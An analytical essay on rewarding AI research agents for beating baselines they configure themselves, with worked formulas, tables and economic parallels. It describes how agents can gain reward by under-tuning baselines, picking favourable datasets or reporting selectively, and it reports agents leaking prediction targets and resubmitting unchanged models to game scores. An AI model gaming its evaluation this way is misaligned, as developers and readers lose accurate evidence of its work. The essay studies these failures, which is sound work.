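# Rewarding an AI research agent for beating a baseline that it sets itself

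## How the reward is computed and what the agent controls

An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes a method, writes the code for it, runs the experiments and reports the result. Most of these agents work on machine learning itself, where experiments run entirely on a computer and produce a numerical result. Developers need to tell good research from bad, either to train the agent or to pick the best of its attempts. One natural measure is the margin, which is the score of the new method minus the score of an existing method, called the baseline. A margin reward is a reward that equals the margin or rises with it.

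The agent can increase the margin between the new method and the baseline by improving the method or, if it controls the baseline, by weakening the baseline. In several current systems, the agent partly controls the baseline. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 24 working systems, lists a weak baseline first among the reasons a finished manuscript may contain no discovery.

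### The vocabulary of one experiment

Suppose an agent is asked to build a better text classifier, a program that sorts a company's incoming emails into complaints, orders and questions. The agent might try extra training on the emails that the classifier most often mislabels. To test this idea, it needs a dataset of several thousand correctly labeled emails. Researchers usually split a dataset into three portions. The classifier learns from the training portion, the agent uses scores on the validation portion to make choices along the way, and the final score comes from the test portion, which is used for neither training nor those choices.

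The agent also needs a metric, a rule that turns the classifier's answers into a single score. The simplest is accuracy, the percentage of emails labeled correctly. But if only one email in twenty is a complaint, a classifier that never outputs "complaint" can still reach 95% accuracy. A company that cares about complaints would do better with balanced accuracy, which averages the percentages of correct labels within each class. The choice of metric can change which of two classifiers scores higher.

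Some choices come before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers) and the batch size (how many emails go into one step). A configuration is one setting of all these choices. Tuning means trying a number of configurations and keeping the one with the best validation score, and the tuning budget is the number tried or the compute spent. Tuning is routine, but it sometimes matters more than the idea under test. Scores also depend on the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and the order of the emails. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with somewhat different scores. To account for this, researchers usually run several seeds and report the mean and the spread.

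A score of 83 means little by itself, so the agent also runs an existing method, the baseline, on the same emails. A competitor is any existing method that could have served as the baseline, whether or not the agent ran it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control, and calls it "strong" only if it was tuned with at least as much care and compute as the new method. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends identical configuration budgets for every approach in a study. These guidelines come from COSEAL, a network of researchers who study how to select and configure algorithms. They also recommend choosing test problems for their relevance to the research question, regardless of how the new method scores on them.

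### The reported margin

The margin as the agent measures it is

R = S(m; D, u) − S(b, h; D, u)

Here S is a score, m is the new method in the configuration the agent settled on, b is the baseline, h is the baseline's configuration, D is the set of datasets and u is the metric.

In this arrangement, the agent sets everything inside the brackets. It invents m, which is its job. It also picks b from the competitors, writes or adapts the code for b, decides how many configurations to try before settling on h, and selects D and u. It decides how many seeds to run and which runs to report. Once it has made these choices, the computer calculates the score.

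Human researchers have this freedom too, and using it need not be improper. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) examined two papers on grouping cancer patients into subtypes from molecular data. One team had compared its method with three competitors on 34 datasets from a public cancer archive, and the other had used nine competitors and ten datasets from the same archive. Only one competitor appeared in both papers, and the teams ran it with different settings, such as 10 iterations in one paper and 30 in the other. They also counted success differently. Both designs are defensible, and each gives its own R. A human team makes such choices a few times a year, while an agent in training makes them over and over, with a reward attached each time.

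How much of the formula an agent controls varies by system. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes an early end-to-end agent that controls nearly all of it and was built to work without human-written starting code. The agent writes a prototype, tunes it in a second stage into what its makers call "a robust experimental baseline", and then develops the research idea on top of it. It also fetches its own datasets, from Hugging Face where possible. Tuning ends once the training curves settle and the code runs on at least two datasets, whereas work on the new idea continues until the compute budget runs out. The unequal tuning budget is therefore part of the system's design rather than something the agent learned.

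*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system from Google that uses its self-made baseline only to filter ideas. One component reproduces a published method on a subset of the benchmark (a standard collection of test problems), and others implement a new idea and compare it with that baseline. An idea that shows potential but doesn't yet win goes back for tuning or code changes, for a limited number of rounds. The reproduced baseline gets no such rounds. An idea that passes this stage must then beat the originally published result on the full benchmark, and the agent cannot lower that result. The system improved on 86 of 107 published results under this procedure.

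### The true margin, and where the difference comes from

What a margin reward should track is progress over the best that already exists. Let D₀ and u₀ be the reference datasets and metric, the ones the field cares about. Let c be the strongest competitor on them, and let t stand for a well-tuned configuration of whichever existing method it follows. The true margin is then

V = S(m; D₀, u₀) − S(c, t; D₀, u₀)

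with m well tuned too, and every score an average over seeds. If V is negative, the field already had something better. Nobody can compute V exactly, since that would take a run of every competitor and an endless search for better configurations, and a field may not even agree on its reference datasets. Researchers can approximate it, though, and it gives the word "excess" a definite meaning: the excess is R − V.

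The excess splits into three parts. To find them, start from the agent's comparison and correct one thing at a time. Move the same two systems, unchanged, to the reference datasets and metric, and the margin changes by the selection part. Then tune the baseline properly, which takes away the under-tuning part. Finally replace the baseline with the strongest competitor, and what disappears is the omission part. In symbols:

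- selection = R − (S(m; D₀, u₀) − S(b, h; D₀, u₀))
- under-tuning = S(b, t; D₀, u₀) − S(b, h; D₀, u₀)
- omission = S(c, t; D₀, u₀) − S(b, t; D₀, u₀)

Adding the three lines cancels the baseline's tuned and untuned scores and leaves R − S(m; D₀, u₀) + S(c, t; D₀, u₀), which equals R − V.

Suppose the email classifier produces these accuracies, in percent:

| System | Agent's datasets | Reference datasets |
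|---|---|---|
| New method | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| Included baseline, untuned | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Included baseline, tuned | not run | 79.0 |
| Strongest competitor, tuned | not run | 80.5 |

The agent reports a margin of 83.0 − 78.0, or 5.0 points. The true margin is 80.0 − 80.5, or −0.5, because the agent's system scores below the strongest competitor. The excess is therefore 5.5 points. On the reference datasets, the same two systems are only 3.5 points apart, so the selection part is 1.5. Tuning raises the baseline from 76.5 to 79.0, so the under-tuning part is 2.5. The strongest competitor scores 1.5 points above the tuned baseline, so the omission part is 1.5.

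Datasets that are equally easier for both systems do not help the agent, because only the difference between the two gains counts. In the example, the agent's choice of datasets adds 3.0 points to the new method's score and 1.5 to the baseline's, a difference of 1.5. The selection part can be negative if the agent chooses datasets on which its method does relatively badly. The under-tuning and omission parts cannot be negative as long as t is the best known configuration and c is the best competitor. A lucky random seed increases the selection part, because it raises R but averages out on the reference side. The order of the corrections changes the size of the parts but not their total. For example, tuning might raise the baseline's score by 4 points on the agent's datasets and by 2.5 on the reference ones, so the under-tuning part depends on whether tuning is corrected before or after the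 choice of datasets.

The split also assumes that the agent tuned its new method well. If it didn't, the true margin would be higher than the table implies and the excess smaller. This is the less likely mistake, because every point the agent gains by tuning its own method adds directly to R.

The reward does not depend on the agent's intent. An agent that ran out of compute before it could tune the baseline gets the same 2.5 points as one that learned in training to skip the tuning. It matters, however, whether the excess grows under optimisation pressure. If it grows, that is a Goodhart effect, in which the link between a measure and its goal weakens once someone optimises the measure.

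### What happens when the margin becomes a reward

Training by reward works on comparisons between attempts. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, set out the standard procedure, group-relative policy optimisation or GRPO. For one research task the agent makes n separate attempts. The environment runs each attempt's final solution and returns a score, r₁ to rₙ. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score,

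Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

and then adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive A become more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. The groups can be large. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran 256 attempts at a time on one of their two research problems.

Suppose the score is the reported margin, and a group of three attempts uses the same new method on the example's reference datasets. The first attempt compares the method with the untuned baseline and reports 3.5. The second tunes the baseline first and reports 1.0. The third runs the strongest competitor and reports −0.5. The average is 1.33, so the three values of A are about +2.17, −0.33 and −1.83. The update makes the comparison with the untuned baseline more likely and pushes hardest against the comparison with the strongest competitor, which is the most informative,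 even though the method is equally good in all three attempts. This can happen without the agent scheming or even representing what it is doing, as long as some attempts in the group happen to have weaker baselines than others.

In the milder version, selection by score, the developers leave the model unchanged and keep the attempts that score best. One agent in *FML-bench* (2026), a study of search strategies in research agents, keeps a change to its code only if the validation score strictly improves. If the score were instead the agent's own measurement of its margin over the baseline, a change that weakened the baseline could pass this test as easily as one that improved the method. The damage would be limited to one project unless the surviving attempts were added to the agent's instructions or training data.

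### When someone else fixes the baseline

If the baseline's score is instead a constant k that the agent cannot change, rewarding the margin produces exactly the same training as rewarding the raw score. Each attempt's margin is its method's score minus k, and the group's average margin contains the same k, so k cancels when the average is subtracted. This is a special case of a general result, which *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) restates: subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the agent's action leaves the expected update unchanged. "Baseline" there means a number used to steady the training, but the same algebra applies. The result does not cover a baseline that the agent sets itself, because that baseline depends on the agent's action.

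*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can improve training algorithms, is a clear example of the fixed arrangement. It gives the agent four hours to rewrite the code in a research repository, then runs that code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scores the result with an evaluator the agent never had access to. The baseline is the repository's original code, run and scored the same way, so the two runs differ only in their source code. The baseline was hard to beat, and 124 of 290 attempts scored below it.

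Si and colleagues also supplied the baseline, the data and the metric, and let the agent change only the method. They put the evaluation code out of the agent's reach because, during early development, models had several times altered a language model's attention mechanism in a way that leaked the text it was supposed to predict. An agent that cannot change the baseline still has an incentive to find a shortcut, and the evaluator is the next place where one might exist.

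A fixed baseline doesn't make R equal to V either. On the task of training a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible, the best solution found by Si and colleagues took 19.7 minutes against the baseline's 35.9, a margin of 16.2 minutes. The best human solution at the time, which the researchers report alongside these two figures, took under 2.1 minutes. Against that solution, the margin is about −17.6 minutes, and the agent did nothing to cause the difference between the two margins. On their other task, training a model for mathematical reasoning, the best solution reached 69.4% accuracy against a baseline of 48.0%. A language model that sorted the ideas classified the winning one as hyperparameter tuning, which means it needed only changes to existing settings. If that label is right, a well-tuned version of the supplied baseline would have closed the gap.

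Other fixed baselines are stronger. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), ten of the twenty baselines that agents had to beat were already tuned in their source papers. An agent restricted to hyperparameter search, with the same compute, performed well below the unrestricted agent on every benchmark. A supplied baseline may be weak or strong, but its strength is the same for every attempt. A weak one can therefore mislead readers about the size of an advance without teaching the agent to prefer weak comparisons.

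Someone has to supply a fixed baseline. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave their agent a published paper and its code and let it iterate until its method beat the paper's. They considered it premature to let agents select and reproduce a baseline themselves, because agents still failed too often at reproducing published work. Within a year, reproducing a baseline was a routine step in ScientistTwo, and who should set the baseline became a practical question.

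### Where opinions part

The split is an identity, but people can reasonably disagree about how much each route adds to the reward. If tuning rarely moves a baseline by more than a few tenths of a point, the 5.5 points of excess in the example are a gross exaggeration. Evidence from research by humans suggests that weak comparisons are at least common. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had a language model build simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading science journals. On 12 of them, the simple baseline matched or beat the published deep learning method.

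Agents may not take these routes even when the reward allows them. Evidence on reward hacking, meaning reward earned in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose, only partly shows whether they do. An audit of ScientistTwo's output found one violation of the task rules in 50 cases before the system's own correction step and none after it. But this kind of audit checks code against stated rules, and an under-tuned baseline may not break any of them.

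A weak baseline may be hard to notice from the finished paper alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested an automated auditor on the output of AI research systems, looking for flaws such as favourable benchmark choice and selective reporting. Given only the finished paper, the auditor was 51% accurate, about the same as chance. With the logs and code, it reached 74%. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

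## The case for rewarding improvement over a baseline

A method's raw score depends on how hard the task is as well as on how good the method is. If a developer worried about weak baselines rewarded the raw score instead, an agent that picks its own datasets could raise its reward by picking easy ones. Suppose one attempt at the email classifier uses short, formulaic emails and reaches 92% accuracy, where an existing method reaches 91%. Another attempt uses long, rambling emails and reaches 71%, where the existing method reaches 64%. The first attempt's raw score is 21 points higher, but the second is probably the better research because it improves on the existing method by 7 points rather than 1.

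To see why subtraction helps, treat a score as the sum of the method's merit q, the easiness of the data e, and some noise:

S(m; D) = q(m) + e(D) + noise

The baseline's score on the same data contains the same e(D). The margin is therefore q(m) − q(b) plus whatever noise is left.

This adjustment is unnecessary when every attempt at a task uses the same data, because GRPO already removes the effect of difficulty by subtracting the group's average reward. It matters when developers compare results across tasks, or when attempts in one group use different data, which happens all the time if the agent designs its own experiments.

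Subtracting the baseline also treats every point as equal, which is a rough approximation. Raising a score from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while raising it from 94% to 99% removes five sixths of them. Some researchers therefore divide the margin by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score.

### How pairing reduces noise

Running both systems on the same test examples also cancels some of the noise that comes from which examples happened to be chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one candidate scores 50% and another scores 60%, the difference means more when both sat the same exam, because one year's questions may be easier than another's.

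Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the size of the effect. Let a and b be the two systems' scores on a single test example, and n the number of examples. The variance of the difference between their average scores is

(Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)) / n

The covariance is positive when the two systems tend to fail on the same examples. If each system has its own test set, the covariance term disappears and the variance is larger.

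Suppose a new classifier and a baseline both label the same 1,000 emails:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New method right | 755 | 75 |
| New method wrong | 45 | 125 |

On the same 1,000 emails, the new method scores 83.0% and the baseline 80.0%, a margin of 3.0 points. The per-email variances are 0.141 and 0.160. Both systems are right on 75.5% of the emails, so the covariance is 0.755 − 0.83 × 0.80, or 0.091. The per-email variance of the difference is then 0.119, which gives the margin a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 5.1. If the same scores came from separate sets of 1,000 emails, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the interval would run from −0.4 to 6.4, so the improvement could be luck. Each system would then need about 2,500 emails to match the paired test's precision.

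The margin is only slightly less noisy than the new method's raw score, with a standard error of 1.1 points here compared with 1.2, because subtracting the baseline adds the baseline's own noise. For two equally variable systems, the margin is less noisy than the raw score only if the correlation between their scores is above 0.5. In this example it is about 0.6.

Pairing, or testing both models on the same questions, removes only some of the noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models near 50% accuracy can be told apart only if they differ by about 11 percentage points in an unpaired test, or 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each problem in the paired test lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Much of the noise left after pairing evidently comes from each model giving different answers to the same problem, which pairing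 cannot cancel.

The same arithmetic applies outside language models. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, test robots on randomly assembled IKEA shelves, some of which are harder to open and search than others. If two robots each face K shelves and share a fraction p of them, the variance of the difference is

2[(1 − p)σ² + B/J] / K

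where σ² is the variation in difficulty between shelves and B/J is the trial noise left after J attempts at each task. When the robots share every shelf, p is 1 and difficulty drops out. Gläßer and colleagues also point out the cost: if everyone knows the shared shelves in advance, developers may adapt their robots to those shelves in particular.

Researchers can also pair random seeds, though the benefits are less certain. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, ran a simulated economy with and without a basic income on the same 22 seeds. The outcomes correlated at between 0.68 and 0.99. In one setting, the paired analysis put the change in a wealth inequality index between −0.052 and −0.027, while ignoring the pairing gave a range of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The study used only one simulator, and the two policies differed only in the basic income. A seed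 may not affect two quite different training methods in the same way, and if their outcomes correlate negatively, pairing increases the variance.

For an agent in training, less noise means fewer updates that reinforce a lucky attempt.

### Rewarding what a paper would claim

Empirical machine learning papers usually claim that a method beats some alternative under stated conditions, and rarely that it achieves a particular score. Miller observes that a model's test score usually has no meaning by itself and makes sense mainly in comparison with other models' scores. A reward based on the margin over a baseline therefore measures the kind of improvement that such a paper would claim.

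Rewarding improvement over a baseline also avoids crediting the agent for performance it didn't produce. If the agent builds its email classifier on a large pretrained language model, the classifier may reach 90% accuracy under any sensible training method. A baseline built on the same language model would also reach 90%, so the margin would be zero and the agent would rightly get no reward, since it added nothing.

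AI4AI-Bench runs the original code and the agent's version under identical conditions, so Chi and colleagues call a win "attributable to the change the agent made". They did not use published scores as a baseline because those may have been tuned for a different evaluation. They also avoided officially released models, which an agent could beat by assembling more data.

The ten tasks use ten different metrics, so Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Above the baseline, the formula is

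0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (x* − b)

where x is the agent's result, b the baseline's and x* the best possible. Below the baseline, the score falls in proportion from 0.1 to 0. They prefer this to a simple win or loss partly because they expect developers to train agents on such tasks. Under a win-or-loss reward, every attempt that fails to beat the baseline looks the same.

Even here, the size of an improvement depends on the units. One task is to remove about 70% of a language model's weights while keeping its perplexity low. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and one submission cut it from 53.4 to 16.2. That closes 71% of the distance to a perfect predictor in raw perplexity, but 30% on the logarithmic scale that Chi and colleagues consider correct.

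Across 29 configurations of six systems, the mean score was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250. The margins are real, but an attributable improvement need not come from a new idea. Of the 263 submissions whose changes a language model could classify, 141 altered only how the run was carried out, such as its length or hyperparameters. Those submissions averaged 0.126, while those that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226.

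Identical conditions don't guarantee a strong baseline either. On a task that involved training a model to solve Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle game, the original algorithm solved 17% of the test boards and several submissions solved all of them. Both were allowed twelve hours, but the original run took only 46 minutes, while the instructions told agents to make meaningful use of the full time. The perfect submissions also replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of optimal solutions, so longer training doesn't fully explain their higher scores.

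### A margin in alignment research

Margins can also measure progress on making AI systems behave well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave research agents the task of training undesirable behaviour out of small language models. Their measure is "safety headroom closed", which for one benchmark is

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

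A value of 1 means the trained model reaches a perfect score, 0 means no change, and a negative value means it got worse. The baseline is the model's score before the agent does anything, which the researchers measured and gave to the agent at the start. On one hallucination benchmark the baseline was 0.577, so a method that raised the score to 0.70 would close 0.123 / 0.423, or 29%, of the gap to a perfect score.

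An agent that set its own baseline could still inflate the measure, even after dividing by the headroom. If it reported a starting score of 0.50 instead of 0.577, the same trained model would appear to close 40% of the headroom.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and combined the results in a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is at or below its baseline. The rules banned training on benchmark data and copying answers from a stronger model. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly damaged general knowledge,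 arithmetic or instruction-following.

An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the headroom that the best method closed on each of the ten failures:

| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
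| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims its source does not support | 40% |
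| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures show improvement over an untreated model, and the best existing remedy might have done nearly as well. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals built on a single published approach. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also chose the model with the most room to improve.

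The comparison with human researchers comes closer to a test against competitors. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

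I would be wrong to read that as a fair contest, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as one.

 The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

The tests on unfamiliar material are better evidence. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the responses from 1 (safest) to 10. The agents' methods did better than the untreated model on almost every failure and conversation length.

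Larger margins did not always mean safer models, however. Chen and colleagues audited four deception methods from different points on the leaderboard. The untreated model scored 7.5 on the audit, the lowest-ranked method 8.1, a method near the median 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The winner showed no visible benefit over the method near the median, although four methods are too few to establish a general pattern. The breadth of the benchmarks also mattered. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others.

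Keeping the baseline out of the agent's reach did not prevent all cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

### Why let the agent build the baseline

In both studies, people had to prepare the comparison. Chi and colleagues needed repositories with a working training algorithm, a fixed starting model and a metric that one GPU could recompute within half a day. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before admitting each benchmark. That work is manageable for ten tasks, but much less so for the thousands a developer might want for training.

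A new problem may have no reference implementation. The agent could build one, since it is already writing code for the same data and metric. If developers insist on supplying every baseline, they confine the agent to problems that people have already prepared. Chen and colleagues face a related limit. Some alignment failures are too new to have benchmarks, so the agents have nothing to optimise.

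Supplied baselines also go out of date. Once agents routinely beat the original pruning algorithm by a wide margin, beating it again is little evidence of progress in the field. An agent that searches the literature could replace the old algorithm with a newer baseline.

Setting a baseline also takes skill. A good researcher can find the strongest competitor, get someone else's code to run properly and decide what counts as equal conditions. An agent that is always given its baseline gets no practice at this, and will need the skill on the first problem that comes without one. This is a reasonable argument for having the agent set its own baselines during training, but rewarding the margin alone will not teach it to set them fairly, since a fairer comparison often earns a smaller reward. The developer needs a further check, such as an independent rerun or a rule requiring equal tuning budgets.

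### What supporters have to concede

A margin over a baseline measures improvement only on the chosen metric. In a longer experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of unsafe behaviour together. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6, while another reached 48.0 but failed a separate check because it refused too many harmless requests. In the main experiments, instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but these drops passed the capability check because they were within its margin of error. Supporters of margin rewards can accept these limits and add more checks, as Chen and colleagues did.

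The statistical argument is limited, because pairing makes the reported margin more precise whether the baseline is good or bad. In the example with 1,000 emails, the interval from 0.9 to 5.1 would look just as convincing if nobody had tuned the baseline. More test emails would narrow the interval, but the margin would still be inflated.

The two studies support rewarding margins in general more than rewarding margins over a baseline that the agent sets. In AI4AI-Bench, the agent could not change the original algorithm's score or the final evaluator. In the alignment study, the researchers measured the starting score and ran the evaluation under a separate user account. Neither study shows how a margin reward works when the agent controls the baseline.

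## The case against letting the rewarded agent set the baseline

When the agent controls the baseline, tuning it can lower the agent's reward in two ways. Each tuning run may raise the baseline's score, which shrinks the margin, and it uses compute that could have gone into the new method.

### How a fixed budget gets divided

Suppose the agent can afford N configurations in total and gives j of them to the baseline. Let M(n) be the new method's expected score once the agent has tried n configurations and kept the best, and let B(n) be the same for the baseline. The expected margin is

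M(N − j) − B(j)

Extra tries don't normally lower the expected best score, so M and B both rise or stay flat as n increases. Moving one configuration from the method to the baseline therefore can't increase the margin and will usually reduce it. The agent does best with the smallest j the rules allow, whether or not its method is good.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose the new method is no better than the old one. For both, the accuracy of a randomly chosen configuration follows a normal distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The agent has 20 configurations to spend:

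| Configurations for method / baseline | Method's expected best | Baseline's expected best | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 0.0 |
| 14 / 6 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 0.9 |
| 17 / 3 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 1.9 |
| 19 / 1 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 3.7 |

The equal split correctly shows no advance. The most lopsided split shows an apparent advance of 3.7 points, of which 3.1 come from tuning the baseline less and 0.6 from tuning the method more. Tuning has diminishing returns, so the agent gains little from a nineteenth try on the method and a lot from withholding a second try on the baseline. The apparent advance is proportional to the assumed spread between configurations, so a spread of 0.2 points would reduce it to 0.37 points.

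One exception is that tuning the baseline can teach the agent something useful, because new methods are often modifications of the baseline and a learning rate that suits one may suit the other. But the agent could apply that lesson to its own method and still report the baseline at its default settings. If no rule makes it report the best configuration it found, extra tries on the baseline can even help it, because it could report the worst one. In this example, the worst of ten configurations averages 76.9%.

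### Selection without intent

An agent does not have to work any of this out, because training also rewards baselines that are weak by chance. To see how strongly, write the reported margin as R = q + w, where q is the method's advantage over a fairly tuned baseline and w is the number of points added by the baseline's weakness. Both vary from one attempt to the next. If they vary independently and follow normal distributions, then the expected share of w in a high-scoring attempt's lead over the group average is

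Var(w) / (Var(q) + Var(w))

Suppose q has a standard deviation of 1 point and w of 2 points. Then w accounts for 4/5 of the variance in scores, so if an attempt scores 5 points above average, about 4 of those points come from a weak baseline. If each update reweights attempts by score, the agent drifts towards weak baselines, and the average of w rises roughly in proportion to its variance.

The drift is worse when real improvements are rare. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) measured how often one agent could make them. They took five papers that had won recognition at 2025 machine learning conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the datasets, evaluation scripts and baselines. An agent running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, then had 12 hours and $10 of model use to beat the strongest baseline. It made three attempts per paper,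 and one of the 15 succeeded.

The success came on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series, where the agent beat the baseline by an average of 11.5% across two versions of the metric. It scored higher than the baseline on one version (0.589 against 0.448) and lower on the other (0.525 against 0.573). On other tasks, the agent often fell far short of the baseline. Its three attempts at a reinforcement learning task averaged a return of 580, while the baseline reached 3,395.

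Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best attempt on each task another 12 hours and $10, but most of these runs made no further progress. In some runs, they also told the agent the central idea of the missing method. On two tasks, the agent managed to implement the idea but still scored below the baseline, which suggests that it struggled mainly with carrying out research ideas rather than coming up with them. In contrast, the agent could have left a baseline untuned with no effort.

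GPT-5 is an old model by now. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, and found similar unreliability. Later systems, including ScientistTwo and the agents in AI4AI-Bench, have done better on other tasks, but those tasks differ too much from ResearchGym's to show a clear trend.

The argument is weaker for better agents, but it still applies. Suppose one attempt in five happens to use a baseline so poor that any method would beat it. If only one in 15 of the other attempts beats a sound baseline, about 79% of wins come from poor baselines. If 60% of the other attempts succeed, that share falls to 29%.

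Agents probably produce poor baselines even when they aren't rewarded for it. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that agents often committed to a method without basic checks such as reproducing the baseline. Their agents had little to gain from this carelessness because the baseline scores were supplied. If an agent were rewarded for its margin over a baseline it made itself, the same carelessness would increase its reward.

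### Two results from economics

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Incentive pay makes the teacher work harder, but it also shifts effort from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure, to teaching the basic skills it covers.

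They prove a stronger result about a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor does it, and a careless job is worth nothing even if it finishes on time. Time spent on one goal is taken from the other. Any bonus for punctuality then makes the contractor put all their effort into finishing on time, so the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk, but only if the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

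For a research agent, the margin over the baseline is like a builder's punctuality, and the care the agent puts into the baseline is like the quality of the building work. If a margin over a neglected baseline is worthless, the theorem implies that developers should not reward the margin. This is hard to do in training because an agent learns nothing from a reward that never varies, so the developer would need a different signal.

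The agent's incentive is also worse than the contractor's, because tuning the baseline reduces the agent's reward even when it has spare compute. Careful building work earns the contractor no bonus but doesn't reduce the bonus either, so a contractor with a free afternoon might as well do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom briefly consider workers who manipulate the measure, and they assume that this wastes resources, which limits how much manipulation is worthwhile. Under-tuning a baseline saves resources, so that limit doesn't apply to the agent.

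A closer parallel is relative pay, where a worker's reward depends on how they compare with colleagues. A worker can then gain by making a colleague do worse, which economists call sabotage. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, showed that such firms can reduce uncooperative behaviour by narrowing the gap between high and low pay.

The baseline is like a colleague competing with the agent, except that nobody defends it. A colleague can guard his work, complain to a manager or retaliate. A baseline is usually a program published by someone who doesn't know that an agent is running it with poor settings. That person might object after reading the resulting paper, but training may produce no paper, or thousands of them.

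Lazear's remedy of shrinking the reward also works less well here. Halving the reward per point of margin halves both the incentive to weaken the baseline and the incentive to improve the method, so the agent still prefers the same split of compute between them. Smaller rewards would help only if the agent faced a separate penalty for weak comparisons that didn't shrink with the reward.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

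*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A reward for the margin over the baseline can produce all four.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for high values of the measure also selects for high error. The 4/5 share in the example above is one case, and an attempt whose baseline was run with an unlucky random seed is another. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind as apparently the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high values. A reader of the agent's paper could do that, but discounting wouldn't help in training, because multiplying every margin by the same fraction leaves the ranking of attempts unchanged.

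The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the effect is weak when errors are normally distributed, and more of the measure still means more of the goal. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the email classifier, but the same concern applies. Most baselines might be a point or two too weak, while a few contain a bug that lowers their accuracy by 30 points. The largest margins in a training run would then come mainly from bugs.

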